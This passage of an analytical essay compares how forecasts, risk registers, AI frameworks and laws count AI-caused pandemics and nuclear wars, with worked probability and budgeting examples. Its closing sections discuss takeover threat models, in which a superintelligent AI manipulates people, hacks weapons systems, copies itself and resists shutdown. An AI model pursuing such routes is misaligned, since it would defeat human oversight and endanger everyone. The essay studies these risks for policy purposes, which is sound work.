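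The superforecasters' median estimates allow a rough check on how they read the categories. If an AI system caused extinction with an engineered pathogen, that would fit the wording of both the AI question and the engineered-pathogen question. Anyone who counted such cases under both could not consistently give them a higher probability than all extinctions from engineered pathogens, which got 0.01%. By the same reasoning, extinction caused by AI using nuclear weapons could get at most 0.074%. These two limits add up to less than a quarter of the 0.38% for AI. So the superforecasters either expected AI to cause extinction mainly by other means, which would contradict the premise that an AI catastrophe would have to use existing weapons, or left out AI's use of pathogens and nuclear weapons when they estimated the risks from those weapons. Medians from different questions need not fit together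 exactly, especially when slightly different people answer them, but this gap is large.

### Counting an event twice or splitting it

Samotsvety (2024), a table from a group of forecasters with strong records, explicitly counts an event under every heading it fits. Seven of the group's members estimated the chance that each of several calamities would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. They gave 23% for war, 10% for AI and 2.2% for biological weapons. Their example of overlap is a biological weapon that AI invents and somebody uses in a third world war, which would count under AI, biological weapons and that war. An AI-made pandemic would count under AI and biological weapons, and an AI-triggered war under AI and war.

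The forecasters did not all apply this rule with confidence. One wrote that it was unclear whether wars caused by AI counted in the AI row. Another assumed that they did, and showed the effect. This forecaster gave a 40% chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths due to AI if it did, and a 20% chance if it did not:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

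Both conditional figures explicitly include wars fought with AI. The resulting 40% is the highest estimate in a row that starts at 1%, so some of that range may come from disagreement about what belongs in the row. It is unclear how much, because the other forecasters did not say how many of the AI deaths they forecast would happen in wars.

A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, splits the credit instead. *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* offers nuclear, AI, pandemic and climate as answers. To count, a disaster has to kill 100,000 people or displace more than 10 million within a year. If AI sets off one of the other disasters, the market pays out equally on AI and on the "primary source of human cost". The AI-made pandemic would therefore count as half AI and half pandemic, and the AI-triggered nuclear war as half AI and half nuclear.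 If AI started a conventional war, AI would get the whole payout, because war is not one of the answers.

This equal split gives the same result as averaging over every order when a catastrophe needed both an AI system and a weapon. It is a sensible way to pay bettors, because their shares must add up to one. It is less informative about how often AI will be involved, because ten pandemics started by AI would count as only five AI disasters. In a copy of the page from December 2025, traders gave AI 13%, pandemics 63%, climate 21% and nuclear disasters 3%. One trader suspected that the AI and nuclear figures were too low, because either kind of disaster might kill the winners before they could enjoy their winnings.

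### Failures and rogue systems

Some forecasting questions cover only cases in which an AI system goes wrong. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), on the forecasting site Metaculus, people estimate the probability that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a particular cause. For AI, the cause is an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". The forecast for that cause was 25% in June 2026, from 468 forecasters, down from 37% in late 2024. For "biotechnology or bioengineered organisms", the forecast was 23% in March 2025.

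Engineers use "failure mode" to mean a way a system can go wrong. A false alarm is plainly a failure, so the AI-triggered war clearly counts, even though the phrase may make people think of superintelligence. The AI-made pandemic counts both under AI and as a catastrophe due to bioengineered organisms. The terrorist's attack is harder to classify because the chatbot did what its user asked, but it may also have failed if its developer intended it to refuse. If the developer had built no safeguards, the AI system did not fail, and the same attack with the same virus might not count under AI.

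A small Manifold market on when a rogue AI will cause at least a million deaths has a stricter rule. It counts only actions that the system's operators did not expect and could not reasonably have predicted, and it excludes cases in which they knew of the risk and ignored it. Fewer disasters would therefore qualify if people became better at predicting them. For example, deaths from an AI-made pandemic would not count as caused by rogue AI if a safety team had warned the company that its system might release a pathogen and the company had gone ahead anyway.

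Another Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 deaths*, requires that the incident be a "direct consequence" of what the AI system decided, did or produced, and that it would not have happened without AI. The AI-triggered war would usually meet the second condition. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because a human leader decided to launch. Hart and Honoré would still trace the war to the AI despite that mistaken decision, but someone using the ordinary meaning of "direct" might not.

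### Government assessments

The US government's main assessment comes closest to counting by weapon. In 2022, Congress ordered a study of global catastrophic risk over the next thirty years. RAND's resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

The study gives AI its own chapter, but the first consequence it lists for AI is that it "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The second is that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and perhaps disempower humans. The pandemic entry includes pathogens made with synthetic biology. An AI-made pandemic and an AI-triggered nuclear war would therefore count as a pandemic and a nuclear war that AI amplified. However, one of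 the study's charts separates "AI's effects on existing risks" from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", and a capable system that released a virus for its own ends would seem to belong in the second category.

Willis and colleagues give no probability for AI, so this choice doesn't change any of their estimates. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain and say there is little evidence for estimating it. For nuclear war this century, they found published estimates from negligible to more than 80%. The classification does affect their advice. Under AI, they treat response and recovery as "not applicable", because nobody knows which path a catastrophe would take. Under pandemics, they recommend faster development of medical countermeasures, better communication and plans for disaster recovery. All of these would help after an AI-made pandemic, but an official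 who read only the AI column would not see them.

The UK's National Risk Register goes further towards counting risks by event. It describes a reasonable worst case for each acute emergency, such as a pandemic, a large biological attack or a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time and can make acute emergencies more likely, and in 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate document. An AI-made pandemic would therefore fall under the pandemic or biological attack entries, and an AI-triggered war between other states under nuclear miscalculation. This suits emergency planners, who need about as many hospital beds and shelters for an emergency whether or not AI caused it.

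### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since used two other approaches. Its 2025 study of biological risks asked about a "human-caused epidemic", which puts a terrorist's attack under epidemics. The wording does not clearly cover a pandemic made by an AI whose builders did not want an epidemic, and released by a helper who may not have known what the virus was.

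The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts catastrophes under AI first. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, both from any cause and "directly caused by AI". The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and AI is only a capable assistant. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert put that chance at 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

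The report also calls these catastrophes "AI-related", a much broader term. Nearly everyone would agree that the AI-triggered war was related to AI, but a strict reader could say that missiles directly caused the deaths and that AI caused only the launch. The AI-made pandemic fits "directly caused by AI" better, since the system intended and arranged the deaths, though the same reader could object that the virus was the direct cause.

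Participants disagreed about which catastrophes to count under AI. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave it a small share rejected this and treated the main dangers from other sources as separate. They disagreed partly about facts, such as how far armies will rely on AI. But two people who agreed about every fact could still disagree if one counted any war fought with AI under AI and the other counted only wars that AI had started.

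The panel also considered much smaller events, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. So they counted misuse and accidents as AI harm, along with systems that act against human wishes.

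*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger survey, in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, all from AI and divided by type of harm. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's previous answers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the experts gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and the same chance for weapons and other means of mass harm that AI makes possible.

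MIT Sloan lists people using AI to design bioweapons as an example of the risks in the survey, so the terrorist's attack counts under AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions AI systems pursuing unintended goals separately from the use of dangerous capabilities in weapons or cyberattacks, and the AI-made pandemic could fit either. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. The 12% figures are far higher, but the panel used an exceptionally high threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity.

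Axios reported that almost all the AI industry leaders who privately shared their greatest fear named a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly and quietly to stop. The leaders named the pathogen, while the journalists reported the danger as one from AI. Both descriptions are accurate, so a pollster who asked these leaders to choose between "AI" and "pandemics" could get either answer.

### Company frameworks and laws

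AI companies and legislators usually treat AI's help with weapons as a risk from AI, and divide that risk by the kind of weapon or behaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lists the capabilities the company tests for, has separate categories for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 separates misuse, including help with biological weapons, from misalignment. The terrorist's attack fits one category in each framework, but the AI-made pandemic fits more than one because it involves both a biological capability and a system that escapes human direction.

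The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks they have to assess. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Chin uses a similar list, but divides loss of control into sudden and gradual forms and adds environmental and geopolitical risks. The AI-made pandemic would come under both CBRN and loss of control in the code. Developers have to assess and reduce both risks, so the overlap causes them no difficulty.

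California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model can meet the definition by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a human did it. The terrorist's attack meets the first of these conditions, and the AI-made pandemic could meet all three.

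The law also contains a limited but-for test. It excludes risks from information a model provides if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere. A chatbot that repeated a textbook to a terrorist would not create a catastrophic risk under the law, but one that solved a problem no textbook covers might.

None of these rules deals well with AI-triggered war. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and that exclusion would probably cover a US early-warning system. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. OpenAI's framework mostly covers what a model could help somebody do, rather than errors such as an early-warning system misreading a radar signal. A list of AI risks compiled from these documents would include AI-made pandemics several times but might omit AI-triggered war.

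These documents put weapons under AI because the organizations that wrote them regulate or build AI, so they aren't evidence against the counting premise. They have no entries for natural pandemics or for nuclear wars in general. A law on companies that sell synthetic DNA could, with equal justification, put an AI-enabled biological attack under biosecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, which grew out of meetings on AI's role in biology, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and the military, concludes that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". That is a fair description, but anyone who publishes a risk table still has to choose where to list it.

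### Where the two events would be counted

The table shows the most natural reading of each source's wording. Most sources would count the AI-made pandemic at least partly under AI, but the AI-triggered war often falls under nuclear war alone or outside the list. The two government assessments come closest to counting AI catastrophes under the weapons they use, but they are also the two sources that give no probability for AI that this choice could change.

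| Source | What it measures | AI-made pandemic | AI-triggered nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | A million deaths, a billion deaths or extinction by 2100 | AI if superintelligent, and engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Unaligned AI, with a possible overlap with engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
| Tournament of 2022 | Death of 10% of humanity in five years, or extinction | AI and engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons, and probably AI |
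| Samotsvety | A million direct deaths in one year | AI and biological weapons | AI and war |
| Metaculus | The cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurs | AI and biotechnology | AI and nuclear war |
| *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* | 100,000 deaths or 10 million people displaced in a year | Half AI, half pandemic | Half AI, half nuclear |
| Willis and colleagues | Serious global setback or extinction, with no probability for AI | Pandemics amplified by AI, or unaligned AI | Nuclear war amplified by AI |
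| UK risk register | Reasonable worst case for each emergency | Pandemic or biological attack | Nuclear miscalculation, if other states fight the war |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 study | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Unclear | Not covered |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Death of 10% of humanity in five years | AI | Unclear, because of the word "directly" |
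| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Probability and severity of 24 AI risks | AI, under weapons or unintended goals | AI, but the type is unclear |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks from general-purpose AI | AI, under CBRN and loss of control | Outside, if the system is purely military |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | AI | Probably outside, if the system is the US government's |

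## Double counting in risk totals and shares

Listing an AI-made pandemic under both AI and engineered pandemics in a risk table is a problem only when someone adds up the rows. The sum then counts the same pandemic twice and overstates the forecaster's estimate of the century's total risk. People who want to count AI's risk under existing weapons can use this as an argument, since their rule puts every catastrophe in exactly one row. But other rules do that too, and it is hard to tell how much double counting published figures contain.

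### When it is correct to add probabilities

Suppose that at most one catastrophe will happen this century. If no catastrophe can belong to two categories, the categories are exclusive, and the total risk is the sum of the rows. If some catastrophes belong to both A and B, the sum includes them twice, so the correct total is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If a forecaster gives 4% to AI catastrophes, 3% to engineered pandemics and 1% to events that are both, the total is 6%. A reader who sees only the 4% and the 3% can tell only that the total is between 4%, if every engineered pandemic would also be an AI catastrophe, and 7%, if none would.

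With three categories, the forecaster also has to add back once the risk that all three share. The AI-invented biological weapon in Samotsvety's example of a world war belongs in three rows, so adding the rows counts it three times. Subtracting the overlap between each pair of rows then removes it three times, which leaves it out of the total.

People sometimes knowingly add overlapping categories because the error is small. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the chance that the world will change so much that ordinary pandemic forecasts no longer apply. It adds the superforecasters' 0.9% for extinction to their 2.75% for AI that transforms society, which gives 3.65%. This treats the two outcomes as mutually exclusive, although AI could transform society and then kill everyone, and the paper acknowledges that the superforecasters probably don't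 see them as exclusive. Even if every extinction followed such a transformation, the correct figure would be 2.75%, so the error is at most 0.9 percentage points.

### Several catastrophes in one century

The sum of the rows can also be too high when no catastrophe fits two categories. A nuclear war in 2040 and an unrelated pandemic in 2075 are two events, and each belongs in one row. But a century that contains both is still only one century with a catastrophe in it, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than the sum. If the risks are independent, the chance is

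1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

For risks of 4% and 3%, this gives 6.9% instead of 7%. For risks of 40% and 30%, it gives 58% instead of 70%. The correction is tiny when the risks are small, but overlap can be large at any level of risk, because all of a 3% risk might also belong in another row.

These effects are hard to tell apart in Ord's table. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists rows that the usual summaries leave out, including 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity and 1 in 50 for a group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology. With these, the rows add up to about 19%. Ord's own total, which Hadshar quotes, is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. If the risks were independent, and each row gave the chance of a catastrophe if nothing else happened first, the total would be 17.8%, which would explain about half of the gap. The rest could come from overlap. It could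 also come from rounding, since lowering the AI row from 10% to 8% would close most of the gap, and Ord warns that any row could easily be three times too high or too low.

### Different forecasters on each question

A total can also be too high because the estimates for each risk come from different people. On a public forecasting site, someone worried about AI may answer the question about AI and skip the one about nuclear war, while someone worried about nuclear war may do the opposite. Each estimate then comes mostly from the people most worried about that risk, and the estimates can add up to more than any one forecaster's own total.

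Even when the same people answer every question, their median estimates for separate risks may not add up to their median total. In this made-up example, three forecasters estimate two mutually exclusive risks, and each gives a total equal to the sum of their own two estimates.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Ben | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Chloe | 10% | 2% | 12% |
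| Median | 2% | 2% | 6% |

The medians for the individual risks add up to 4%, but the median total is 6%, even though no forecaster made a mistake. Averages would add up (4.3% and 2.7% make 7%), but a single extreme forecaster can move an average a lot, which is a good reason to publish medians. The gap is smaller when the people who give high figures for one risk also give high figures for the others, and it disappears if the forecasters rank in the same order, from lowest figure to highest, on every question.

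### Six paths counted in four ways

To see the effect of the counting rule, suppose a single forecaster thinks a catastrophe could happen in exactly six separate ways, and that at most one of them will occur.

| Path | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takes over without using weapons | 2% |
| AI acts alone and uses a pathogen | 1% |
| People use AI to make a pathogen they could not otherwise make | 1% |
| A pathogen causes a catastrophe without any help from AI | 1% |
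| A fault in an AI system sets off a nuclear war | 0.5% |
| A nuclear war starts without AI | 0.5% |

The total is 6%, and no counting rule can change that. But AI's part of it ranges from 2% to 4.5%.

| Rule | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons | Sum of the rows | AI without the takeover path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count by instrument | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Count under AI if AI is the initiator, otherwise by instrument | 3.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 6% | 1.5% |
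| Count every but-for cause | 4.5% | 3% | 1% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| Split joint paths equally | 3.25% | 2% | 0.75% | 6% | 1.25% |

Three of the paths need both AI and a weapon, and together they have a 2.5% chance. Counting each path under every but-for cause puts these three in two rows each, so the rows add up to 8.5%, which is 2.5 points more than the chance of a catastrophe. Each row is still correct by itself, as with attributable fractions. For example, the risk would fall by 4.5 points without AI, provided nobody found another way to do the same harm.

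Pathogens are the largest danger when the forecaster counts by instrument, and AI is the largest under the other three rules. A newspaper could therefore report either one as the main threat to humanity, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same under every rule.

The last column of the table leaves out the path in which AI takes over without using weapons, as anyone who accepts the route premise would. The total falls to 4%, and counting by instrument assigns none of it to AI, although 2.5 of those 4 percentage points would not exist without AI. AI's share would still be zero if the three joint paths had a chance of 25%, or of 0.0025%. The zero follows from the counting rule and the route premise, so it can't be evidence that AI is safe or adds little to the danger from pathogens and warheads.

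Adding up rows that list every but-for cause would count some of the risk more than once. Avoiding this is not a reason to prefer the counting premise, because counting by initiator and splitting joint paths also give rows that add up to 6%. A forecaster could avoid choosing a rule by publishing an estimate for each of the six paths, which readers could add up in whatever way suited their purpose. However, people would then have to estimate the probabilities of narrower events, about which they know even less.

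### The forecasts that add up to 132%

Real forecasts rarely come divided into exclusive paths, so people have tried to work out the overlap from the totals. The Metaculus series on global catastrophes, which asks what the cause will be if one occurs, has been a tempting place to try. A member of an online forum added up seven of its forecasts:

- 34% for AI
- 30% for nuclear war
- 27% for biotechnology
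- 21% for other causes
- 11% for natural pandemics
- 6% for climate change or geoengineering
- 3% for nanotechnology

These forecasts add up to 132%. Because the list includes "other causes", it covers every catastrophe, so the total should be 100% if each catastrophe had only one cause. The forum member tentatively treated the extra 32 points as overlap, and guessed that half of the biotechnology catastrophes would also be AI catastrophes. That came to roughly 15 points, or almost half of AI's 34%. Overlap between AI and nuclear war might account for much of the remaining excess.

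The forum member reasonably found this suspicious, because if all 32 extra points were overlap with AI, only 2 of AI's 34 points would be left for catastrophes that involve AI and nothing else on the list. The estimate that nearly half of AI risk is biological comes from the guess about biotechnology, not from the 132% total. Someone who guessed a tenth instead of a half could reach the same total by assuming more overlap elsewhere.

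The extra 32 points may come from overestimates rather than overlap. Different people answer each question, and overestimating each of the seven causes by an average of less than 5 points would produce the whole excess. The site can score these forecasts only if a catastrophe happens, so people will probably never lose points for inconsistent figures. Metaculus has also asked separately how likely a catastrophe from each cause is by 2100. Another forum member added up those forecasts and got about 14%, which was below the site's forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. That total seems to show no overlap, even though the site's other set of questions seems to show a great deal.

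People who estimate the overlap directly disagree just as much. One forum member put the overlap between AI risk and biological risk at nearly 100% in the near and medium term, because bioweapons seemed the only method with a decent chance of working. Another thought that people using AI to make bioweapons accounted for far less than half of the total, and that a superintelligent system would have so many ways to attack that blocking one would hardly matter. Adding up forecasts can't settle this dispute about the route premise, because forecasters have to take a side on it before they can give an estimate.

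### The total in the 2022 tournament

In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the risks from separate causes added up to less than the total. The superforecasters' median chances of a catastrophe by 2100 from nuclear weapons, AI and engineered pathogens sum to 6.93%. Hadshar also gives 1% for natural pathogens and 0.05% for other natural causes, which brings the sum to just under 8%, while the median for a catastrophe of any kind was 9.05%. Double counting would raise the sum, but a sum below the total does not prove that the superforecasters counted nothing twice.

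The rows add up to 1.1 points less than the total, but they could still overlap, because the total also covers causes that have no row, such as climate change or a huge conventional war. For a single consistent forecaster, the total would equal the sum of the rows, minus the overlap, plus the risk from the missing causes. The figures would fit no overlap and 1.1 points from missing causes, but also 2 points of overlap and 3.1 points from missing causes.

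The figures also come from more than one forecaster. The organisers asked for the total as its own question rather than working it out from the rows, and not everybody answered the separate survey on pathogens. The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty about the median. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reprints an interval of 6.13% to 10.25% around the total, which includes 8%.

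The gap for extinction is harder to dismiss. The rows add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% that the superforecasters gave for extinction from any cause, and below the bottom of that estimate's interval (0.55%). Perhaps they were thinking of dangers with no row, or perhaps the medians fail to add up, as Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's do. Either way, the gap does not measure overlap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks, which weakens the second explanation.

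Adding up the experts' rows would be even less informative. The 12% for an AI catastrophe comes from AI experts, while the experts' total of 20% comes from specialists in several fields. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. If each row came from specialists in that danger, the sum of the rows would not be anyone's estimate of the total risk.

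### An estimate that divides AI's risk in half

Some forecasters avoid overlap by deciding in advance where mixed cases go. The 2023 contest entry that put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 12% counts every mixed case as loss of control. Its estimates of 5.7% for loss of control and 6.0% for everything else therefore don't overlap and can be added.

The entrants started from two Metaculus forecasts of May 2023. One gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. The other gave a 46% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, AI would be the cause. The entrants multiplied these to get 17%, then divided by 65%, their figure for the chance that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. This gave a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if it does. They judged that 22% of such catastrophes would be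 permanent and involve loss of control, and that another 23% would be permanent and have some other AI-related cause.

The even split therefore comes from the entrants' judgements about competition, the speed of progress and the chance of recovery. The starting figure may also be unsuitable, because the Metaculus question is about a failure of AI, while the entrants attribute 65% of AI catastrophes to causes other than loss of control, including people deliberately using AI systems that work as intended. Dividing by 65% also assumes that no AI catastrophe would happen if general intelligence had not arrived by 2070.

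The split also doesn't show that half of AI's risk involves existing weapons. Both halves include some catastrophes that use those weapons, but the second also includes permanent dictatorships and a gradual loss of human values under competitive pressure, which need no weapon on the premise's list. To find the biological share, a reader would have to ask the entrants for a different division. Adding the 12% to a separate estimate for engineered pandemics would bring back the double counting that the entrants avoided.

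### Risks that each field leaves to another

The opposite mistake is to leave a joint risk out of every row. Suppose three teams share the work in the six-path example. The AI team counts only takeovers without weapons, because it expects specialists in pandemics and nuclear war to cover the rest. Those specialists leave out anything that involves AI, because they expect the AI team to cover it. The three teams report 2%, 1% and 0.5%, which add up to 3.5% instead of 6%. The missing 2.5 points come from the same three paths that raised the total to 8.5% when they were counted twice.

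Ord's table may omit a risk in this way. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five problems that "unaligned AI" might cover, from systems that ignore their operators' wishes to systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of working normally. Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI could cover all five. It could also cover only some, because he thought the others negligible or did not estimate them. If he did not include AI's effect on nuclear strategy in either the AI row or the nuclear row, the table omits that danger, even if readers assume the nuclear row covers it.

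Researchers in these fields see a similar risk of neglect. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* calls for more attention to cases in which AI meets technologies as destructive as nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting that brought AI and biosecurity specialists together to compare how each community defines and assesses risk. *AI and Biorisk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of neglect in the other direction, because a focus on AI alone may draw attention away from gaps in biosecurity that exist with or without AI.

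Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a joint risk is being neglected. One contest entrant searched Open Philanthropy's database for grants on AI and biology together and found none. A reader replied that the funder's biosecurity programme already did quite a lot of this work, much of it through general grants on biological risk and through its own staff. If the reader was right, the work existed without a heading of its own, so a list of headings is poor evidence of neglect. RAND's newsletter item *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) presents AI, nuclear war and pandemics as three separate threats, but the study it summarises, by Willis and colleagues, treats AI as something that makes the other two worse.

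A different omission arises when people estimate existential risk in two steps, by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that humanity never recovers. This leaves out any future in which humans permanently lose control of their affairs without a catastrophe. If *E* is a permanent loss of humanity's potential and *C* is a catastrophe, the full risk is

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*),

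and the two steps give only the first term. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on keeping the second, because gradual changes in institutions could take away people's power for good. A future that includes more than one of their three forms of *E*, such as disempowerment followed by extinction, still counts only once.

### Why a share of the risk is not a share of the budget

People argue about these shares partly because they expect the shares to guide funding. *Critical Review of The Precipice* says that accurate estimates help people to align their efforts and resources "in proportion to the amount of risk posed by different causes". If a government followed that advice and used the six-path table to divide $100 million, it would spend $33 million on AI risk if it counted by instrument, $54 million if it split joint paths and $58 million if it counted by initiator. The dangers and the available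 projects would be the same in each case, so something must be wrong with the advice.

An extra dollar should go where it would reduce the total risk most. That depends on how large each danger is, whether anyone knows how to reduce it, and how much other people already spend on it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have reasoned like this. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. But when Hadshar's colleagues asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending money on these risks, they gave the most to nuclear weapons and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time, while nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

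Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among several independent risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the aim is to maximise the product of the chances of surviving each one. If *sᵢ* is the present chance of surviving risk *i*, *aᵢ* is how much each dollar raises it and *vᵢ* is the money spent, the product is

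(*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × … × (*sₙ* + *aₙvₙ*).

The best plan gives priority to the risks with the lowest ratio of *s* to *a*. A dollar therefore does more good where it raises the chance of survival faster and where that chance is low. For example, if the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

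The starting level matters much less when the risks are less extreme. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga compared a risk that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with one that it has a 99% chance of surviving. The first risk is ten times as large, but reducing it by a small amount is worth only 10% more than reducing the second by the same amount. Size would matter more if each dollar removed a fixed fraction of a risk, since a hundredth of a 10% risk is ten times a hundredth of a 1% risk. Whether money works that way depends on the available projects and can't be determined from a risk table. The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, so a planner who used overlapping rows for AI and pandemics would get the wrong answer.

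Another limitation of probability shares is that they treat every catastrophe as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the concept, defends this assumption for existential catastrophes, on the grounds that they usually differ much more in probability than in severity. But it also notes that a future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one, and that AI could bring humanity closer to realising its potential as well as endanger it. The assumption is even weaker for a table with a threshold of a million deaths, because one row may consist mostly of events just above the threshold and another mostly of extinctions.

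Elga and colleagues also tested how people divide such a budget. In their first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each aimed at a different disaster. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare the dangers one at a time. In the six-path example, a plan that prevented half of the pandemics people could make only with AI would carry the label "from 6% to 5.5%", whether the table listed those pandemics under AI or under biology.

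## Whether guarding the weapons guards against AI

A government that trusted its risk estimates would still need to know which spending would reduce the risks. According to the chokepoint premise, the best way to reduce a risk that works through a weapon is to guard access to the weapon. This holds for AI only if the safeguards work against an AI system, or someone with an AI system's help, and do more good than the same effort spent on AI itself.

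### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards and colleagues make the optimistic case in their *Noema* essay. They write that one species can drive another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI cannot yet do any of these things, and that people would have chances to intervene before it could.

AI systems depend on people for energy, materials, chips and networks, so they do not compete with people for resources. A superintelligent system would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do all the mining, shipping, chip-making and building. Richards and colleagues think a fully automated economy is a long way off, and that each major step towards it would be a "natural checkpoint". To kill people directly, a system would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments could refuse to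 build weapons that work without human control. It would affect the climate through data centres and power plants, and people decide whether to build those.

A clever system might persuade people to build the power plants or deploy the weapons for it. The essay proposes training people and developing software to resist manipulation by AI, as companies already do against phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). This is not very reassuring, because phishing still works on some people after years of training, and the AI systems in Smith's bacterium scenario had to fool only one laboratory and pay one helper.

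Only the checkpoint about weapons of mass destruction is the kind of chokepoint the premise describes. Whether to automate the economy and whether to build data centres are decisions about AI. The essay therefore better supports the view that people could stop AI somewhere than the view that the weapon is the best place to stop it.

### Before and after superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues rebuild this reasoning as an argument with three premises. The first is that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. The second lists five of them:

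- building superintelligent AI at all;
- giving up control of the resources it needs;
- fully automating the economy;
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- losing the ability to shut it down.

The third premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they reach. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Swoboda and colleagues trace parts of the argument to the psychologist Steven Pinker and to Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Pinker advised against building a malevolent doomsday computer, and Schmidt asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Schmidt has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

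The last four checkpoints come after a superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and colleagues think they would probably fail. Such a system could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion with deepfakes and persuasive posts, and break into military networks through flaws nobody else had found. It would not need anyone to give it access to weapons. It could also store copies of itself in many places and become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage.

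Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence. If a system greatly outdoes people at almost everything, including persuasion, people will struggle to keep it away from anything they guard. The criticism is weaker against a system that is brilliant at biology but mediocre at deception, and it does not apply to a terrorist using a chatbot. Hacking may also achieve less than the criticism implies, because some steps in launching a missile or growing a virus require people. The system would have to deceive, pay or threaten somebody, who might refuse or report it.

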